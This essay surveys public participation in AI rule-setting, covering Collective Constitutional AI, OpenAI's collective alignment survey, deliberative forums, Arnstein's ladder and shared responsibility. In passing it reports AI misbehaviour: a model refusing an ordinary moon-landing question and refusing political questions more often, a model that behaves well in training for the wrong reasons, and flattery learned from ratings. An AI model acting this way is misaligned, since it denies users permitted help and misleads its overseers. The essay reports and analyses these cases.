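| | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Agree overall | Polis score |
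|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 73% | (81 ÷ 102) × (31 ÷ 52) = 0.47 |
| Statement B | 95 of 100 | 10 of 50 | 70% | (96 ÷ 102) × (11 ÷ 52) = 0.20 |

The two statements are almost equally popular overall, but A scores more than twice as high because most people in both groups accept it. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which would give A 0.60 and B 0.20.

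The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says the formula is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", and that even one small group can keep a statement's score low. If all 1,000 people in one group support a statement but only 2 of the 20 people in a second group do, the statement scores about 0.14.

The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had put all 150 people in the example into one group, A would have scored 0.73 and B 0.70. Dividing people into more groups usually lowers every score, because each score is then the product of more numbers below 1.

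### From votes to principles

In the American exercise, Polis found two groups. The median statement scored 0.70, so the groups agreed on a great deal. To decide how many statements to keep, Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They chose this number partly because the training method already worked with a constitution of that size. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with the support of about 85% of each group.

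Such a high threshold favours statements that few people would object to. The final constitution omits the examples about protecting free speech, putting marginalised communities first, and weighing individual liberty against the common good. A developer might most want to know what the public thinks about these questions, but a method based on consensus leaves the developer to decide them.

The researchers merged similar statements so that repetition would not give any idea extra weight. But if ten people independently ask for honesty, honesty may matter more to them than convenience. The final principles still reflect some of that difference, since four mention honesty and only one mentions convenience. The researchers acknowledge that they did not weight the principles and that some are probably more important to people than others.

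They then rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Other principles call for the response that is "least scary" or has "the least jealousy towards humans". One favours answers "without filter", while another rules out advice on breaking the law. The constitution does not explain how to resolve such conflicts, so the model has to resolve them.

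About half of the public constitution's ideas also appear in Anthropic's. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and more often describes behaviour to aim for than behaviour to avoid.

### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained the models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model applies the written principles itself. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to harmful prompts, and is trained on the rewritten versions. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices are the training data for a second model, which supplies the reward signal.

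The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. Both had the same starting point, data, prompts and number of training steps, so only the constitution differed. Few other efforts to involve the public have made a controlled comparison like this, and before-and-after figures cannot substitute for one.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
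|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in rating points | 6 (±9.1) | 8 (±9.2) |
| Harmlessness, in rating points | 0 (±8.9) | 22 (±8.9) |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |

The bias test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when it has too little information to answer a question. For example, the model might be told that a wheelchair user and a cyclist both applied for a job, then be asked which of them was unreliable. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The nine dimensions include age, race, religion and disability. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The emphasis on objectivity may also have helped, since a model that has learned to be impartial should be more likely to answer that there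 is too little information.

The harmlessness result is less favourable. Paid raters tried to provoke both models and chose the better response. The model with Anthropic's constitution led by 22 points, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant and conclude that the models are equivalent. They label this row "harmfulness" in their results table, which would reverse its meaning, but they describe harmlessness in both their text and their method. The public's rules made the model less biased and perhaps very slightly easier to provoke into harmful answers.

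When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model refused more often when asked for political opinions. Its answers to opinion-poll questions were also consistently 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of both conservative and liberal Americans, apparently because the members of the public who wrote its rules had asked for an impartial assistant rather than one that shared their opinions.

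The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and they trained only one model on each constitution. Repeating the training several times would show how much the scores vary by chance. They also used the same harmful prompts to train both models, although prompts about accessibility or balance might have taught the public's principles better.

### OpenAI's survey of August 2025

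OpenAI started from rules it had already written and looked for places where people disagreed with them. In 2023 it had given ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting public views. By February 2025 it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and it used some early findings in that month's version of its model specification. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents that version as a move towards more customisation and intellectual freedom.

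OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the first full exercise, with more than 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. OpenAI showed each person between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings. All of them could read English, but they could give their explanations in their own languages. OpenAI did not ask them to read its rules, which are long.

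OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the written rules. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, a typical participant would have agreed with the model on about five of the six pairs that four answers form, compared with three for someone who ranked the answers at random.

The 80% does not mean that four in five people approve of OpenAI's rules, because the rules can often be read in several ways and the model had to choose one. The model was also trained on human preference data, so some of its agreement with people may come from that training rather than the rules. OpenAI acknowledges both problems. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

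**From disagreements to proposed rules.** OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new wording. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read people's responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicide, which the automated method missed. However, the second method is limited by how many comments a researcher can read, and a million people's comments would be too many.

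OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy and changes already under way. Proposals to change higher-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whoever or whatever it is about | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
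| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards |

*Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, describes the clarification on political content as one of several adopted changes. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", which left it unclear whether a speech in favour of a named candidate was allowed. The new text allows such a speech if it does not manipulate people by exploiting their individual characteristics.

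The refusal is the most informative of the three decisions. A participant sees one letter tailored to one voter, which looks harmless, but OpenAI has to consider a campaign that sends ten million. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* forbid campaigns from creating individualised messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one. OpenAI designed the study to find out what individuals wanted in particular conversations and did not ask them to weigh the wider effects. It could reasonably treat their answers as incomplete for that reason, though it could also have told participants about those effects and asked them again.

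### Later rounds

In a follow-up, OpenAI focused on the reasons behind people's choices. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that participants in the 2025 survey had rated or written and removed the unclear or irrelevant ones, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Many conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context.

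The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. It is easier to use, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. As with Polis, searching for agreement removes much of the information about what divides people.

To test the criteria, they recruited 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, and asked them to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it on about three pairs in four. Written criteria therefore partly capture what a group wants, but they only weakly predict what any one person will prefer.

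Hitzig and colleagues then used the criteria to compare five versions of GPT-5. Those that reasoned before answering scored higher than the ordinary chat versions, and an internal version that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest. This suggests that the crowd's wishes are roughly consistent with safety. But the researchers caution that a higher score is not always better, because some criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

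For the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic instead had its staff write the text and seek comments from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. Experts can find contradictions that a vote would not reveal, but their comments can't show what a representative group of users would accept.

### Deliberation

Surveys and votes record the opinions people already hold. Many people have never considered whether a chatbot should remember their conversations, so their first answer may be little more than a guess. Deliberation means discussion among participants who have been given balanced information before they state a view. A typical process has four stages:

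1. The organisers invite people at random and choose the participants by lot from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education.
2. Participants receive a briefing that sets out the arguments on each side, ideally checked by people who disagree with one another.
3. They discuss the subject in small groups, usually with a moderator, and question experts.
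4. They either answer a survey individually or write recommendations together.

Selecting participants by lot reduces self-selection but does not remove it, because people can still decline the invitation. Whoever writes the briefing has considerable influence, because participants will spend most of their time on the options it describes.

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online community forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The forum used Deliberative Polling, in which participants answer the same survey before and after their discussions. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI's effects. By the end, majorities were willing to let chatbots use past conversations to improve their answers, and to let them seem human, as long as users were told.

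As with the surveys before and after the Harvard talk, people's answers may change for reasons other than the discussion, so organisers should also survey a comparison group that does not take part. Even if the discussion did change people's minds, the change may not be an improvement, because a one-sided briefing could also change them.

Meta said it would use the forum's results in developing its AI products. In January 2025 it gave its chatbot a memory for details from users' conversations, which fits what participants had supported. But OpenAI had begun adding a similar feature to ChatGPT a year earlier, so Meta had a strong commercial reason to add one anyway. In December 2025 Meta also began, in most countries, to use people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they see. Participants had approved the use of past conversations to improve a chatbot's answers, and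 that approval does not extend to advertising.

Meta and Stanford held another forum on AI agents in 2024, with participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In 2025 Stanford began a joint forum with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. A shared forum makes it harder for one company to choose only the questions that suit it, although the companies can still agree to avoid a subject.

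Belgium's government convened a citizens' panel on AI while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. The panel's 60 members, chosen by lot, met for three weekends between February and April. They heard from experts, wrote a joint report on how Europe should approach AI and presented it to the government.

A panel of 60 is useful because its members give reasons and find compromises, which can help a government see why people object to a policy and what would make it acceptable. It is too small to measure public opinion. If half its members support a proposal, support in the whole country could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower.

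The panel met too late to affect the text of the AI Act, Europe's most important AI law. EU negotiators had agreed on the Act's main contents in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, while the panel was still meeting. The panel's recommendations could still influence how governments applied the Act or what they did next. A panel that met in 2022 could have put its proposals to the negotiators.

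### Assemblies with the power to decide

The Belgian panel was advisory, as nearly all such bodies are, but some AI campaigners want citizens' assemblies whose decisions governments would have to carry out. Similarly, the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion has long demanded that governments be "led by" the decisions of a citizens' assembly.

Governments can fall short of strong promises that are not legally binding, as France did with its climate convention of 150 citizens. In 2019 President Macron said that the convention's proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The convention made 149 proposals, and the government weakened or dropped many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their proposals into account.

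If a fully binding assembly makes a bad rule, voters can't remove its members as they could remove a government, because the assembly has already disbanded. An assembly may also approve a rule that no developer knows how to train a model to follow. These objections are weaker when the assembly decides a narrow question, such as whether a chatbot may imitate a dead relative, than when it decides whether a country should ban superintelligence.

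A citizens' assembly can have more than an advisory role without having full power to decide. Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019, and its parliament must discuss their recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair worked through the details of the abortion question before voters decided it in a 2018 referendum.

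A developer could also bind itself to outside decisions. Meta already lets its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, decide whether individual posts stay on its platforms, although the board's wider policy recommendations are only advisory. An AI company could similarly promise to adopt any rule that wins 80% support in a deliberative forum, unless it publishes a specific safety reason for refusing. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content would have met that condition. Such a promise would work only if someone outside the company could check that the reason was genuine.

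### Changed rules and changed behaviour

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their rules because of public input. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that the constitution for its Claude 3 models included a new principle on respect for disability rights, taken from Collective Constitutional AI. It was one of 75 principles, but it applied to a widely used product. The September 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credits the survey with several improvements to the rules on safety boundaries and truthfulness. Later entries, from October and December 2025 and August 2026, cover subjects such as mental health and principles for teenagers, and mention no new public survey.

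There is less evidence that these changes improved the models people use. Huang and colleagues measured a reduction in bias, but they tested the whole public constitution, so their result can't show what the disability principle alone did in Claude 3. OpenAI has not published a comparison of how its models handled political requests before and after the new wording. The new wording mainly clarified what the company already intended, so its effect may have been small.

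A developer first has to establish that a model follows a new rule. *SpecEval* (2025) examines how to measure whether models follow their developers' published specifications. OpenAI has its own tests, which try to cover as many of its rules as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI notes that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. A change made after public consultation should therefore come with test conversations that differ from the ones participants saw.

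Compliance tests can't show whether the new rule is better than the old one. To find out, a developer could repeat Anthropic's experiment on a single rule, training one model with the old version and another with the new. A fresh sample of the public could then compare the two models' answers, while specialists counted the harmful ones. The two groups might disagree. For example, many participants in OpenAI's survey wanted more tailored political content, so the public sample would probably prefer a model that provided it, even if that model also made mass manipulation easier.

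## Who takes part, who decides and who is responsible

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much of the public's advice on behaviour rules to adopt. Developers also decide how far to act on the public's ratings, test results and flaw reports. Critics therefore doubt that these forms of participation give people any real say. Some also doubt that ordinary people can judge advanced AI, object that the work is unpaid, or suspect that sharing responsibility among everyone benefits the companies most.

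### Arnstein's ladder

The usual measure of participation comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people's support or correct their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, citizens may advise but officials keep the right to decide, which Arnstein calls tokenism. Citizens first gain real power at partnership, where they negotiate and share decisions with officials, and they have more under delegated power and citizen control.

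| Exercise | What the public did | Who decided | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Awareness Project workshops | Learned about AI and its risks | The project chose the content | Informing |
| Meta's community forum, 2023 | Discussed AI, then answered a survey | Meta | Consultation |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Ranked answers and gave reasons | OpenAI | Consultation |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | Wrote recommendations | Governments | Placation |
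| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Proposed principles and voted on them | Votes settled most of a research model's rules; Anthropic picked one principle for Claude 3 | Between consultation and partnership for the research model, consultation for Claude 3 |

Some of these placements are debatable, but no exercise in the table gave the public a binding say over a product. *The Right to AI* (2025) likewise rates ordinary AI practice as informing or consultation at best.

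Arnstein's ladder doesn't specify what a company would have to promise in order to move up. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, define six levels that do:

- **Level 0:** the company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a public process informs the company, which interprets the results as it likes.
- **Level 2:** the process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed in advance.
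- **Level 3:** the rules are binding if they are feasible.
- **Level 4:** a set event, such as the release of a new model, automatically starts a binding process.
- **Level 5:** the public process also controls when and how such processes take place.

Collective Constitutional AI fits level 1 because it informed Anthropic's work. A company would reach level 2 if it promised to adopt any rule with 80% support unless it published a safety reason for refusing. A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving to a higher level with a poor process, since a company could bind itself to a rule made by uninformed or unrepresentative participants. A higher level gives people more power but doesn't guarantee a safer model.

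Arnstein describes how citizens in Philadelphia reached partnership with the city. The city had written a federal grant application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened to organise a protest against the application unless they had time to revise it. They then replaced the section on citizen participation, and the city submitted their version word for word. Residents got five of the 11 seats on the policy committee, which had to negotiate any differences with them before sending a plan to the city council.

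The residents had leverage because the city wanted their endorsement. Arnstein found that roughly 15 cities shared significant power with citizens, and that all but one did so because of angry demands from citizens. An AI developer generally doesn't need the public's endorsement to release a model, so participants have little to bargain with unless a law gives them a formal role.

### Participation washing

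Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses public involvement to make its decisions look legitimate, or to get useful work from people, without sharing power. They compare it with planning workshops that cities require before granting a permit, where the experts may ignore everything residents tell them. They propose instead a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that in such a partnership communities help to decide whether a model should exist, a question that no AI exercise in the table put to the public.

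Interviews with people in the industry support part of the charge. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts. The practitioners mostly saw participation as a way to make AI benefit society, but it was expensive and scattered across their companies, and openness brought no reward. The researchers concluded that participation gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. However, the interviews ended in January 2023, before Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public about their rules.

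The best reply to the charge is that people can change a decision without being able to veto it. Arnstein, herself a critic of consultation, describes a case in Denver where planners assumed that poor residents needed lessons in consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners agreed to drop the lessons and set up credit institutions instead. Anthropic's principle on disability and OpenAI's clearer rule on political speeches are similar but small successes.

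In Denver, though, the planners had misunderstood the problem, and correcting their mistake cost them little. Consultation is much weaker when the public wants something that would cost the organisation money. Participants in Meta's forum, for example, had no power to stop the company from later using people's conversations to choose advertisements. A request that would reduce a company's income therefore tests the public's influence better than one the company can grant for free.

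*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes audit rights and pause triggers to give participants enforceable power. An audit right would let outsiders inspect a system, and a pause trigger would suspend it when a specified condition is met. A hospital, for example, could agree with its patients' council to switch off a chatbot after three confirmed dosing errors in a month. The patients would not need to run the chatbot or persuade its supplier to stop it each time. Choosing the threshold is difficult because it must catch real danger without shutting down a useful service over chance errors.

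### What people can still judge

As models get better, people can check less of their work. A patient who compares two chatbots' advice on a rare disease may have no way to tell which is right, and could easily prefer the clearer or friendlier answer. AI has achieved gold-medal results at the world finals of a university programming contest and helped make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Very few people could judge such work by reading it.

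Some of the hardest work can be checked without relying on human judgement alone. Software can confirm that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the last, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the software checked the right statement. No such software exists for a treatment plan or an economic policy. Public votes on these can measure whether people find an answer clear and welcome, but they are poor evidence that it is correct.

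Advanced models still make mistakes that almost anyone can see. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers estimated that these five would get all four versions right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers, for an average of 85.8% of the families.

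Models made most of their mistakes on questions about pictures, which people found easiest. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions without any tools. They were right 84% of the time on questions about pictures and 76% on mathematical ones. The models showed the reverse order, scoring 83% on pictures and 98% on mathematics, though their scores aren't directly comparable with people's because they cover only the 136 questions that passed later checks. People are therefore useful checkers for an AI system that reads charts or scanned forms, even if they couldn't match it at mathematics.

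People may also catch errors that a second AI model would miss. When 18 models were given four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 failed the same version, while few failed the other three. A developer that used one of these models to check another could easily have missed the error.

The exam doesn't show how often people outperform AI in general, because the researchers wrote questions to trip up models and kept only those that at least three of the four people had solved. One person isn't a reliable judge either. Across all the candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. If three people each had that accuracy and made mistakes independently, their majority answer would be right about 90% of the time. But people often make the same mistake. When Kelly and colleagues asked about a treaty-like event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty,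 so a majority vote would have been wrong.

Ordinary people are also the best source on their own lives and values. A blind user knows whether a description of a photograph is useful, and no expert can tell a family how much privacy it should give up for a more helpful assistant. But people need to know their options. Surveys in the 1960s found that poor mothers mainly wanted small playgrounds. According to Arnstein, most of them didn't know what else they could ask for, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, people who are asked only which of four chatbot answers they like best can't say that they would rather speak to a nurse.

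### Who does the work and who gains

Much of the public's contribution to AI is unpaid work. Sloane and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures that helped launch modern image recognition. Hundreds of thousands of people had put the pictures online, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled them. Web users also label images when they prove to a website that they are human, and improve traffic forecasts by carrying a phone that runs Google Maps. Many don't realise they are doing this. *Power to the People?* (2022) objects to calling such work participation, because people can participate only if they know they are taking part.

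Arena, the voting site, shows how valuable such contributions can be. If each of its first 10 million comparisons took two minutes, visitors gave about 333,000 hours. At $15 an hour, their work would have cost about $5 million, or 5% of the company's annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2026.

That comparison leaves out what visitors get in return, including free use of advanced models. Arena also has to pay for staff and computing, and its customers are buying a finished evaluation rather than the raw votes. Many visitors probably come for the free answers and don't think of voting as work. The case for payment is stronger for someone who spends an afternoon documenting a dangerous fault that the developer would otherwise have paid a specialist to find.

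Payment also affects who can take part. Philadelphia paid citizen leaders $7 per meeting, worth roughly $60 today. In most cities in the same federal programme, residents didn't know they could claim back babysitting and transport costs. If AI consultations are unpaid, people with spare time and money will find it easier to attend, which adds to the self-selection that already distorts ratings. But payment can encourage the wrong work, as $50 rewards for single failures did at DEF CON in 2024.

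Sloane and colleagues recommend asking users for consent, letting them opt out, and offering to pay those who contribute. OpenAI's rating buttons don't get proper consent if users don't know how much of a conversation one click shares. A notice beside the button explaining this would take little work to add. Paying for each click would make less sense, because a single click is worth very little and payment would attract people who click at random.

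### Many hands and shared responsibility

When many people contribute to a system, it becomes harder to decide who should answer for the harm it does. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies it to machine learning, where one group may choose the data, another train the model, a third adapt it for a product and a fourth monitor its use. The group that adapts the model may work for a different company and know little about the choices the first two groups made.

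Public participation increases the number of people who help to make an AI system. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives a pregnant woman dangerous advice. The developer trained the underlying model partly on users' ratings, a software company built the product, a midwife wrote one of the tests it passed, and the clinic's patients took part in a trial. Cooper and colleagues point out that when users have helped to design a system, others can shift the blame for harm the users suffer onto the users themselves. The software company might say that patients had tried the chatbot and approved it, even though patients who liked its tone had no way to check its medical advice.

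The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people can share responsibility without sharing blame. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. Factory owners who break the law are to blame, but shoppers, retailers and governments also help sustain a system that keeps producing bad conditions, usually while following normal rules. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) argues that everyone who contributes to such a system has a duty to help change it. This duty concerns the future, and people can fulfil it only by acting together, because one shopper's boycott would not change the system.

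Young holds that people with more power to change the system carry more responsibility. In a later book she named four things to consider: power, privilege, interest and collective ability (the ability to act through an existing group). An AI developer has the power to change its model and the privilege of earning income from it. A parent of a vulnerable teenager has a strong interest in safer chatbots but little power alone. A teachers' union has collective ability because it can quickly organise thousands of people to report faults or press for a law. On this account, the developer would have to do far more than the union, and the union more than any single teacher.

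Young's theory only partly fits AI. Developers often say that competition forces them to move fast, much as factory owners say it forces them to keep wages low, and this is the kind of shared system she had in mind. But companies make most of the notable models, and a few people in each company decide when to release them. When a company ignores a known danger, ordinary blame and legal liability apply, and Young never meant her theory to replace them.

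There is also disagreement about whether taking part creates the duty. Gunnemyr argues in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that people who have nothing to do with an injustice may still have to act if they can stop it, just as a passer-by should save a drowning child. A lawmaker who has never used a chatbot would then have a duty to help make chatbots safe, while someone forced to use one at work might be excused. If ability matters more than use, there is a stronger case for asking people who hold power to help with AI safety than for asking every user.

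### How an appeal to everyone can shift the blame

Critics of collective responsibility point to campaigns in which an industry told the public to solve a problem the industry had helped create. In 1953 American packaging and drinks companies helped found Keep America Beautiful, a campaign against litter. Manufacturers were then replacing refillable bottles with throwaway containers, and Vermont had just banned the sale of beer in throwaway bottles. The campaign's best-known advertisement, from 1971, showed a weeping man in Native American dress and told viewers that people start pollution and people can stop it. Meanwhile, the industry fought laws that would have made customers pay a deposit on each container, refunded when they returned it.

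The oil company BP made similar use of the carbon footprint, a measure of the greenhouse gases that a person's activities cause. In the mid-2000s it advertised the idea and offered an online calculator for people to work out their own footprint. Researchers had developed the wider idea of an ecological footprint in the 1990s, and the measure is useful. But a driver who calculates the emissions from commuting doesn't learn how much oil BP plans to sell, and can't alone build a railway as an alternative to driving.

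These cases show that companies appealed to the public while protecting their own business, but it is harder to show that the appeals weakened regulation. Oregon passed a deposit law in 1971, the same year the weeping man advertisement appeared, and several other states followed. People who had learned to dislike litter may even have been more willing to support such laws.

The actions the campaigns asked for matter more than the fact that they addressed everyone. Voting for a deposit law can change what companies have to do, while picking up a bottle leaves the packaging unchanged. Young's theory would favour voting for the law, since she wanted people to organise and change the system. By the same test, an appeal to use AI carefully does less to hold developers responsible than an appeal to report faults publicly or press for binding rules. SV Angel's open letter, which several developers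 signed, mostly makes the first kind of appeal.

Arnstein describes an especially bad case of misplaced responsibility. A young hospital doctor told a father to take his seriously ill baby home and feed it sugar water, and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to a local agency, its board invited him to child-care classes instead of investigating the hospital. An AI company would do much the same if it answered a complaint about dangerous medical advice by recommending a course on writing better prompts.

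Young had the opposite worry, that blaming a few companies would excuse everyone else and make the companies defensive. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, reply that activists against sweatshops blamed Nike by name and that this helped to mobilise shoppers. When clothing companies argued that their long chains of subcontractors put factory conditions beyond their control, activists answered that a company with so little control should invest in monitoring its suppliers.

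AI developers could face the same demand. A developer that can't tell how other companies use its model could require them to report serious faults as a condition of access. Barry and Macdonald also reject the idea that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide among everyone involved. If ten people push a rock onto a car when five would have been enough, each of the ten is still liable. So even if users' ratings helped make a chatbot flatter people, the developer is no less responsible for training on those ratings.

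### Auditors and regulators

Professional auditors and regulators can do things that the public can't. An auditor can examine private records, such as internal test results, and check whether a company followed its own safety rules. A regulator can order a company to hand over those records, and can fine it or stop its product if it refuses. Both can also keep dangerous details secret, which matters because an open contest to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could teach people how to make one.

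Auditors and regulators have weaknesses too. A company usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may be reluctant to lose a client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million for auditing and consulting, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Regulators can depend too heavily on the companies they oversee. The American aviation regulator left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff, before two crashes killed 346 people.

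| Task | Who is best placed to do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing faults in everyday use | Users | They meet situations and languages that testers don't think of |
| Choosing between conflicting values | A representative group with balanced information | Expertise can't settle what people should want |
| Testing for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Vetted specialists | The work needs rare skills and secrecy |
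| Checking whether a developer keeps its promises | Independent auditors | The evidence is in private records |
| Forcing a company to repair or withdraw a model | Regulators and courts | They have legal power |

Most safety problems involve more than one of these tasks. In drug safety, for example, patients can report a side effect without having to prove that the drug caused it.

An AI regulator could also have auditors check whether developers fix the flaws that the public reports, since developers publish little about this. An auditor could pick 200 reports at random, test whether each flaw still occurs, and publish the share that the developer has fixed. Users would then know whether reporting a flaw was worth their time, and the regulator would know which companies to question.
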